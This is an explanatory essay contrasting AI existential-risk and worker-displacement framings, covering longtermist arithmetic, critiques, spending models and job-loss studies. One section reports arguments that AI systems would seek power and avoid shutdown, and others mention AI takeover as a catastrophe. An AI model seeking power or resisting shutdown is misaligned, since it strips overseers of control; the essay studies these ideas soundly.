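# Advanced AI as a question about humanity's future or about workers' livelihoods now

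## The two framings and how they came to be opposed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take a human mind, such as reading, planning and writing software. Among people who agree that AI matters a great deal, some are chiefly concerned with the future of humanity, including whether people will survive the technology and stay in charge of it, and what a good future with it would look like. Others are chiefly concerned with whether working people can earn a living in the next few years.

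Anyone with little time to spend on AI has to choose between the two framings, knowingly or not. Members of the US Congress faced this choice in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had four days in session left before the November election. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promising a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News) describes a different bill, introduced by Senator Ron Wyden in October, that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks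 if the jobless rate jumps.

A lawmaker's office has to decide whether to give its limited time to people who have lost their jobs or to advanced AI that nobody has built yet. One senior lawmaker, speaking anonymously to Solender, preferred to give AI little time at all, saying it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about it in depth if a special committee could do that work for them.

### The terms

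The first view, the long-horizon framing, concerns advanced AI, meaning AI able to do much or most of the work that people do for pay, including systems that do not yet exist. It also concerns superintelligence, a further stage at which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who hold this view worry mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about critics of such warnings, includes a definition that covers both annihilation and any outcome that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. This would include a world in which people survive under machines they can never overrule.

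Many who hold this view are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time because far more people may live in the future than live now. But people who aren't longtermists can share the view if they think AI could kill them within ten years.

The second view, the near-term framing, is about workers' jobs, wages and bargaining power, now and in the next few years. Its main term is displacement, which means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because an employer has found another way to do the work. Displacement therefore includes graduates who are not hired as well as clerks who are fired. The other term is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion and workers receive $60 billion, a labour share of 60%. If income grows to $150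 billion and pay to $75 billion, workers earn more, but their share drops to 50%. Someone can therefore worry about AI's effect on the labour share without predicting any unemployment.

### How the split arose

The dispute predates chatbots. In 2016 Crawford and Calo helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and afterwards published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They argued that fears about AI's possible future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to measure the lasting effects of those systems.

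Crawford and Calo described software that judges were using to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. It wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Chicago's algorithm-generated "heat maps" of people likely to be involved in a shooting made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. A model for predicting complications of pneumonia marked patients with asthma as safe to send home. It had learned from records of people who needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared in them because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the effects of an AI system on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. They mention employment only in passing, for instance among the possible side effects of self-driving cars.

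Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, thought that nobody had to choose, because some actions would address both kinds of threat. He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, published online in 2017 and in print as Baum (2018). He called the two sides "futurists" and "presentists" and asked where each came from. Some futurists want to build a machine with human-level general intelligence, a long-standing goal of the field. Others start from ethics and look for anything that could change the long-run course of civilisation. This leads them to AI, which they compare with nuclear war and climate change and hardly at all with biased software. Presentists start with the AI that exists and ask what it is doing to society. Many are researchers who regard talk of far-off machines as bad science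 and bad for their reputations. One of them, Andrew Ng, compared worrying about such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum also found it ironic that the same principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong leads futurists, who extend it to people not yet born, to pass over racial bias in favour of the far future. His list of presentists' concerns began with discrimination and included disruption to labour markets further down, among military robots and the safety of medical software.

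Baum proposed dividing people instead by whether they develop AI for its own sake or want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could then work together on the professional norms of AI researchers, on technical methods that make any AI safer, and on policy, for example by bringing people who understand AI into government. These proposals are sensible and don't ask either side to give anything up, but they also don't settle which effects on society should come first. Baum expected people within the new alliance to keep disagreeing about that. He called this normal ethical and political debate, and it is the debate the legislator with four days left is stuck in.

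Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the divide itself a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens much later, and that people working on present problems, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, could use forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

In 2023 the argument reached the White House and Downing Street. In March Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a temporary halt to AI development, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, began to warn of its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that these warnings were science fiction presented as science, and that the risks worth attention were "real and here now". Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its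 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They had not asked anyone to ignore present harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with, but he did not mention jobs.

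The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned whether the signatories meant what they had signed. It argued that if they thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In late June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk fearmongering and said they suited the technology companies.

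The philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial twice. In Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, he and the historian Matthew Connelly found it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Price (2024), *Big bang, low bar*, relies on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude ceiling on the risk a society should accept from a technology that might end the human species. He grants that, in general, the rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough catastrophe. He denies that this objection applies to AI, because the probabilities that AI researchers put forward are far from tiny.

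That is a good argument against dismissing the risk, and *Nature*'s editors had no comparable body of expertise to support dismissing it. The argument is less useful for deciding how much time the risk deserves, and Price himself concedes that limited time and money force choices.

Moderates on each side disagree about how much attention each problem deserves, but hardly any of them believe that the other side's problem is imaginary. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article by Brauner and Chan in *TIME* in August 2023, argued that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. On the other side, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepted that long-term risks are serious but objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while today's models already need governing.

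### Jobs move to the centre

In 2023, people who emphasized AI's near-term harms mostly discussed harms other than those to workers' livelihoods. An opinion article in Scientific American that attacked "end-of-humanity hype" began with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, then turned to discrimination and misinformation, and only after that mentioned employers using management software to underpay workers. Two years later, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) still used bias as an example of an immediate harm to contrast with extinction.

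By then the debate was shifting toward jobs, partly because of the AI companies themselves. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the extinction statement, warned that AI could drive unemployment up to 20%. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) pairs this warning with similar remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, another signatory, who was already predicting in 2019 that whole classes of jobs would vanish. Some of the same people, then, have warned about both extinction and job losses.

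Political attention to AI's effect on jobs grew in 2026. By June, public anger over layoffs that people linked to AI was spreading, as Garekar (2026) reported from Philadelphia in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*. In July, two senators, one from each party, were pressing for better data on AI and work. The experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) thought that changed tasks might matter more than mass unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, started from the premise that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today. In December, the subtitle of In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* described the AI industry as "already a disaster for workers".

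When the near-term side shifted its focus from harms like biased risk scores to unemployment, it began to rely partly on forecasts, which it used to criticize its opponents for doing. A researcher can measure bias in a courtroom risk score now, but claims about a wave of unemployment involve some prediction.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already explained why the labels give trouble of this kind. People who say "near-term" or "long-term", they found, are mixing four different things:

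- **Capabilities:** whether to look at the AI of today or at much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that researchers understand fairly well or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or to put the largest first.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the last two are closer to motives for picking a problem. The four do not always align. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations, which would make it near-term in capability and long-term in impact.

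Confusing them has led people to talk past each other. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI poses an existential risk. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

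Here is a rough placing of three issues, as of late 2026.

| | A call-centre layoff today | Mass unemployment in 2032 | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI already on the market | AI able to do much of the work people do for pay | AI well beyond today's, perhaps superintelligence |
| Impacts | Immediate, though a broken career can last decades | About six years away | Date in dispute; possibly permanent |
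| Certainty | The layoff is a fact; AI's part in it may not be | A contested forecast | The most speculative |
| Extremity | Severe for a household, small for a country | Severe for a country | Possibly everyone |

The middle column is hard to classify. Mass unemployment, like loss of control, is a forecast that depends on better AI than today's, though most people would call it "near-term" because it is about jobs. It also falls five to ten years out, a period Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, the "long-term" catastrophe would come before mass unemployment.

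Some of the disagreement remains after the issues are sorted this way, because it is about values. A legislator who thinks the worst-off should come first will focus on displaced workers regardless of the forecasts, while one who gives future people equal weight may not.

The remaining disputes are about timing, attention and policy. People disagree about how soon AI will threaten jobs on a large scale and how far off the dangers to humanity are. If those dangers are a few years away, a legislator needs no theory about future generations to act on them, but if they are a century away, the case for acting depends mostly on such a theory.

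Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 that talk of existential risk draws concern or effort away from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, who tested this claim on the public, call it the distraction hypothesis. Members of the public may be able to worry about both kinds of harm, but a congressional office has limited time. A 2025 Brookings article advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understand existential risk.

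It is unclear whether one set of policy priorities can serve both aims. Longer unemployment benefits would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence could leave all call-centre software on the market. Other measures are harder to assign to one side. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a special committee because of the danger from AI that automates AI research, but the same committee could also take evidence on layoffs.

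## The case for treating AI as a question about humanity's future

The philosophical case for treating AI as a question about humanity's future is older than today's AI industry, and most of its premises have nothing to do with AI. Its best-known defenders, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, all worked on it at Oxford. They begin with how much the world would lose if humanity ended early, then ask what might cause that and what money could do to prevent it. AI is one of the possible causes, and Ord estimates that it is the most likely.

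### The argument from future lives

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would leave no one to live in that time.

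To put a number on this, Bostrom assumes that most lives have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He offers these assumptions as simplifications and doesn't try to prove them.

If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would therefore save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. The 10¹⁶ total is his cautious estimate. If people's descendants could spread through space and live as software, he puts the possible total at 10⁵² lives or more. He had been making estimates of this kind since 2003, when he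 argued that anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He writes that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth it for a slightly better long-run future. In his chart of risks by scope and severity, he classes a recession in one country as only local and endurable. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to put layoffs second, even if they care about the people laid off.

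In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this total includes 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within the century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. These are one careful person's judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against.

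In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned the argument into a comparison of what money can buy. Strong longtermism is their claim that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. Their benchmark is one of the most effective known ways to help people now, mosquito nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

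Greaves and MacAskill argue that an action today can have a lasting effect if it changes the odds of the world entering a condition that persists. Extinction is one such condition. Another is control by a superintelligence, which could copy itself and never die, whether it seized power or a dictator handed power to it. This is their reply to the obvious doubt that the effects of anything done today will fade long before the far future.

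They then assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, which is their main estimate, each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restrictive estimate of 10¹⁴ people, it would still do as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times as much as the nets.

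This argument depends on AI more than it first appears. With 10¹⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that detecting asteroids and preventing pandemics both save fewer lives per dollar than mosquito nets. Only spending on AI saves more, and they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on its cost-effectiveness. Their 1% is a guess. They also calculate that if the chance of catastrophe and the share that $1 billion could prevent were both 0.001%, with the same future population, $100 spent on AI would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the nets would. They call that combination of numbers unreasonable, though they accept that others disagree.

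AI also gives people a reason to care about the long-term future even if they see nothing bad in future people never being born. They need not count extinction as a loss to the unborn. But an AI takeover might leave a huge population in existence, possibly of conscious machines, and it would matter how well or badly they lived.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the value longtermists put on future lives but disputes how they calculate the benefit of reducing risk. Bostrom multiplies a small reduction in risk by a billion years of future. But if the risk is high now and stays high, humanity won't last a billion years. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad uses a model from Ord to show how much this matters.

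Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the future is then the infinite sum v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …, which equals v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or f·v.

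The risk cancels out, so halving it is worth the same however large it is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of something worth 5v, while halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of something worth 50v. Both gains equal half of v, the value of one century.

Bostrom's assumptions give a billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 50 lives, whereas Bostrom calculated a hundred million. His figure would require a risk of about one in ten million per century.

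Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to longtermists. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 4.5v. If one action could somehow lower the risk by 10% in every future century, it would gain five-ninths of v.

The best reply available is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between learning how to destroy itself and learning restraint. If he is right, surviving the next century or two could lead to an extremely long future. Nearly all the gain from cutting this century's risk is then f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ times the value of the safe future, where f is the fraction of this century's risk removed, r is the risk in each dangerous century, and N is the number of dangerous centuries. Thorstad finds the following values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a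 20% risk in each dangerous century:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

This reply depends on the dangerous period being short, and on the risk then dropping to a very low level and staying there. Anyone who gives it needs a reason to expect this, since new technology made the present dangerous and there will be more of it. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that if a country with 5% of the world's people merged with all the others, it would have only twenty times as many people to care about, which is far too small a change to reduce the risk that much. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. But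 in that model consumption is the source of the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new inventions.

Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most to a debate about AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but says it would take too long to discuss. The omission is a serious gap in his case if the risk at issue is AI. But the argument is also awkward for longtermists to rely on, because an AI-backed authority that nobody can remove looks a lot like one of the catastrophes on Greaves and MacAskill's list.

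*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online rebuttal, argues that longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger will pass, and that Thorstad's objection succeeds only if he thinks this is almost impossible. The arithmetic supports the rebuttal, because if Bostrom's billion safe years have only a 1% chance, his hundred million lives become a million, which is still a great many for reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. But the whole case then depends on small probabilities of enormous benefits, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves call their treatment of very small probabilities a controversial assumption that may be essential.

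Thorstad's model weakens the claim that even the tiniest cut in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good, but it leaves plenty of reason to care about large cuts. With ten billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives.

### Discounting, ignorance and duty

Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and a billion years of steady population count for about as much as one undiscounted century. A constant risk of extinction shrinks the total in the same way, so Thorstad's argument doesn't need a discount rate. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject the idea that a person's wellbeing matters less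 because it comes later. Economists are less united; in a survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed with the philosophers.

Ignorance of distant effects is harder to deal with. Greaves and MacAskill imagine somebody in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Hastening the scientific revolution might have been the best thing to do, but this person might well have tried to spread Christianity by force. They answer that people can only decide based on what they know, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is fair, although the person in the Middle Ages would have been just as sure that forced conversion would help.

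Even if helping the far future does the most good, people may not be obliged to do it. Greaves and MacAskill's argument that they are depends on the idea that when enough is at stake, other duties and personal freedoms hardly count. Mogensen rejects that idea in *Staking Our Future*. If he is right, a legislator might have a duty to unemployed constituents that no number of future lives could outweigh.

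The standard argument also applies to fewer choices than its critics tend to assume. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that it deals with a small set of risks and decisions. It can support funding AI safety without requiring anyone to judge an unemployment bill by its effects in the distant future.

### Whether AI would seek power

None of this shows that AI would cause a catastrophe. One of the main reasons to expect one is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would all try to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that power would be useful to them. Money would be useful to him too, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To threaten humanity,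 AI systems would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show that they would.

Some of those arguments are mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if you shuffle the values an agent places on different outcomes, most of the shuffles give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has. When a man helps an old woman across the road, it isn't luck that he doesn't rob her, even though many possible sets of values would have led him to.

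His argument is weaker where he turns to AI systems themselves. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is poor evidence of how a system would act in the middle of a long task, with something to gain.

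Thorstad concludes that if the main arguments for AI catastrophe are shaky, then AI's immediate harms become relatively more attractive to work on, as do poverty, global health and climate change. This is correct, but the relative gain may not matter much. Someone whose estimate of the risk falls from Ord's 10% to 1% still has an estimate ten times as high as the one Greaves and MacAskill used.

### A case that needs no future people

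Bostrom gives several reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on counting future lives. Following the philosopher Robert Adams, he suggests that people may owe some loyalty to a human project they share with their ancestors and descendants. They may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited. Finally, most people alive today would probably favour preventing extinction if they thought it through, which should matter to anyone who believes in democracy.

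A simpler reason is that a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley base their whole case on this. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and from Ord's figures they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. They describe a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

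Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a price on this kind of benefit using the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death. Even with a low official figure of $7 million and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, the package is worth $646 billion, well over its cost.

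The calculation doesn't show that spending on AI safety pays for itself, because by their breakdown no more than about $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. The tenth of a percentage point is also their judgement rather than a measurement.

But Shulman and Thornley are persuasive on why governments shouldn't act on the longtermist argument. The argument would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now. A government that followed it would have to cut programmes that do little to prevent extinction, and they give Social Security and many kinds of medical care as examples. That would take away what people rely on when they lose their jobs. They think that voters would never accept this, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much.

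### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000), but Jones notes that the spending would protect decades of remaining life, so it makes sense to spread the cost over several years. If the danger comes within 10 or 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the money reduces the risk. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

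Jones's model accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the central case, he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade, that at most half of that risk is avoidable, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national output every year. Across ten million simulations with different values for these quantities, the best level averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. These results count only people alive today. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year.

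In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was nothing. That happens when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. Starting from the central case, Jones gets zero if the ten-year risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% as a deliberately low figure for a whole century. Jones's results therefore don't support any spending for someone who expects a risk that small and cares only about people now alive. At that level of risk, the case for spending has to rest on future generations.

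The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of how effective spending would be, for which Jones has no data. He assumes that spending a year's output would remove between 0 and 99% of the avoidable risk, with every value equally likely, so the average of 8.1% partly reflects the range he chose. The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and he applies it to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times as large. Jones regards 1% as conservative because AI researchers in a large survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for existential risk.

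In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is wary of those survey answers, partly because of how the questions frame the problem. He also doubts the comparison with Covid-19, which had a clear death toll and fairly clear costs of prevention. He points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it, so a government can't simply buy safety as a separate item. He offers another comparison, climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of its output.

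Jones's model also doesn't cover who gains and who loses from AI. It contains one representative person, whose income can grow rapidly because of AI, and nobody in it loses a job. That is a reasonable simplification for a question about survival, but a government using the model's answer can't assume that everyone will be able to pay their share.

Even so, Jones's main point holds up well. A risk of about 1% is enough to justify spending far more on prevention, as long as the money can be spent usefully.

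### What people would live for

Lashkari also asks whether some existential catastrophes might kill nobody. His examples include mass unemployment from automation and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work. Bostrom's definition allows for this, because it includes cases where humanity develops mature technology but permanently wastes most of its promise. He imagines a future full of happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient". The question of whether work is such an ingredient predates AI.

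In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced economies would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. He expected machines to destroy jobs faster than the economy could find new uses for labour, but he thought this would be temporary. He thought the lasting difficulty would be how to use the new freedom. He dreaded the adjustment, and pointed to well-off wives of his own time who had no work they needed to do and could find nothing to replace it. Incomes in rich countries have since grown about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than thirty hours a week.

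In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most of the people who do it, and that they should welcome its end. But he worries that if AI also makes the discoveries and solves the moral and practical problems, people may lose the sense that their own efforts bring about anything good. He proposes that they turn to something like games, broadly understood to include craft, sport and any other activity pursued for the skill and the company.

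Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further and supposes that technology can do everything better than people can. Many leisure activities would then lose their purpose too, since there is little reason to go to the gym if a pill makes you fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your head. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would do a better job. Bostrom thinks that a good deal would survive, including pleasure, absorbing experiences and activities that people do for their own sake. People could also set each other goals that rule out mechanical help, and some purposes come from personal ties and can't be handed to a machine, as when a grandson wants to honour his grandmother's memory.

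People who hold the near-term framing can reply that Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom all presume that incomes are already secure. In a 2017 article on whether life without work would be worth living, Danaher openly sets aside the question of how society would share the gains from automation. That question matters most to somebody who has just lost a job in a call centre. Most people depend on wages for their share of what the economy produces, so a society could become immensely rich while those without wages became poor. None of the three writers shows how to prevent this.

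The reply is right about which problem comes first, but solving it wouldn't solve the other. A government that wants to protect people from automation could send them money, shorten the working week, or guarantee everyone a job. If work is only a way to get paid, sending money is the simplest of these. The case for the other two is stronger if people also need something to do that others depend on.

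## The case for treating AI as a question of workers' livelihoods

Most working-age adults live on their own wages or those of someone in their household. People who put livelihoods first build their case on this fact, arguing that losing a job does lasting damage, that this harm is more certain and easier to deal with than a distant catastrophe, and that the workers who bear it have had little say over AI. The Canary, a British left-wing news site, argues that for anyone whose survival depends on selling their labour, "the threat of being replaced by a machine is existential", using the same word as people who worry about extinction.

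Rapid growth wouldn't remove this threat. Two months before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it published three scenarios for the economy. In the most extreme, as In These Times describes it, output grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Four years of such growth would raise output by about 75%, so total pay would rise by nearly a third despite labour's smaller share, but people without jobs would receive none of that pay.

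### What losing a job costs

In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers between 1980 and 1986, using the earnings that employers reported for tax purposes. They looked at people who had spent at least six years with one employer by 1980 and then left a firm that had shrunk by 30% or more from its late-1970s peak. Most people who left such firms had probably lost their jobs for economic reasons, rather than because they had quit or done bad work. The study compared those who left with workers who stayed with one employer until at least 1986.

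Their simplest estimate is a difference-in-differences, which measures how much the gap between two groups widens. These are the average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, of people who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 and of people who kept theirs:

| | 1974–79 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs in late 1981 | $21,868 | $19,759 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,672 | $27,767 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $8,008 |

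The workers who lost their jobs already earned less in the 1970s than those who kept theirs, so only the growth in that gap, about $5,200 a year, counts as the cost of losing the job. Comparing their earnings before and after the loss would put the cost at $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they would have had.

Across everyone in the study who lost a job, earnings fell short of the expected level by 40% of 1979 earnings in the first year and 27% in the fifth. The losses hardly shrank after the third year. If they lasted until retirement at 65, they would total about $80,000 in the money of the time, more than three years' pay. Time out of work explains at most a quarter of that total, and the rest comes from lower pay in later jobs.

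Jacobson and colleagues suggest several reasons why the next job pays less. Some skills are useful mainly to one employer. Some workers had been earning more than the market rate, for instance because of a union. Others had accepted low pay early in their careers in return for higher pay later, and lost their jobs before it came.

The estimate may be too low. A quarter of the workers who lost their jobs never had recorded earnings in the state again, and the economists left them out because they couldn't tell who was unemployed and who had moved away. Counting them all as earning nothing would have made the losses about 15 percentage points larger.

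National data show similar losses. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. Over the next 20 years they lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings if the unemployment rate was below 6% when they lost the job, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year. Greenstone and Looney (2011) estimated that people displaced in recessions lose about $112,100 over 25 years, roughly twice as much as people displaced in other years.

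Earnings losses are smaller in survey data. *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement* finds that earnings were down 25% in the year after job loss but only about 9% six or more years later. Much of the remaining loss came from people losing another job, and those who didn't were earning only 1% less. AI would cause repeated job losses if people retrained for work that it then learned to do.

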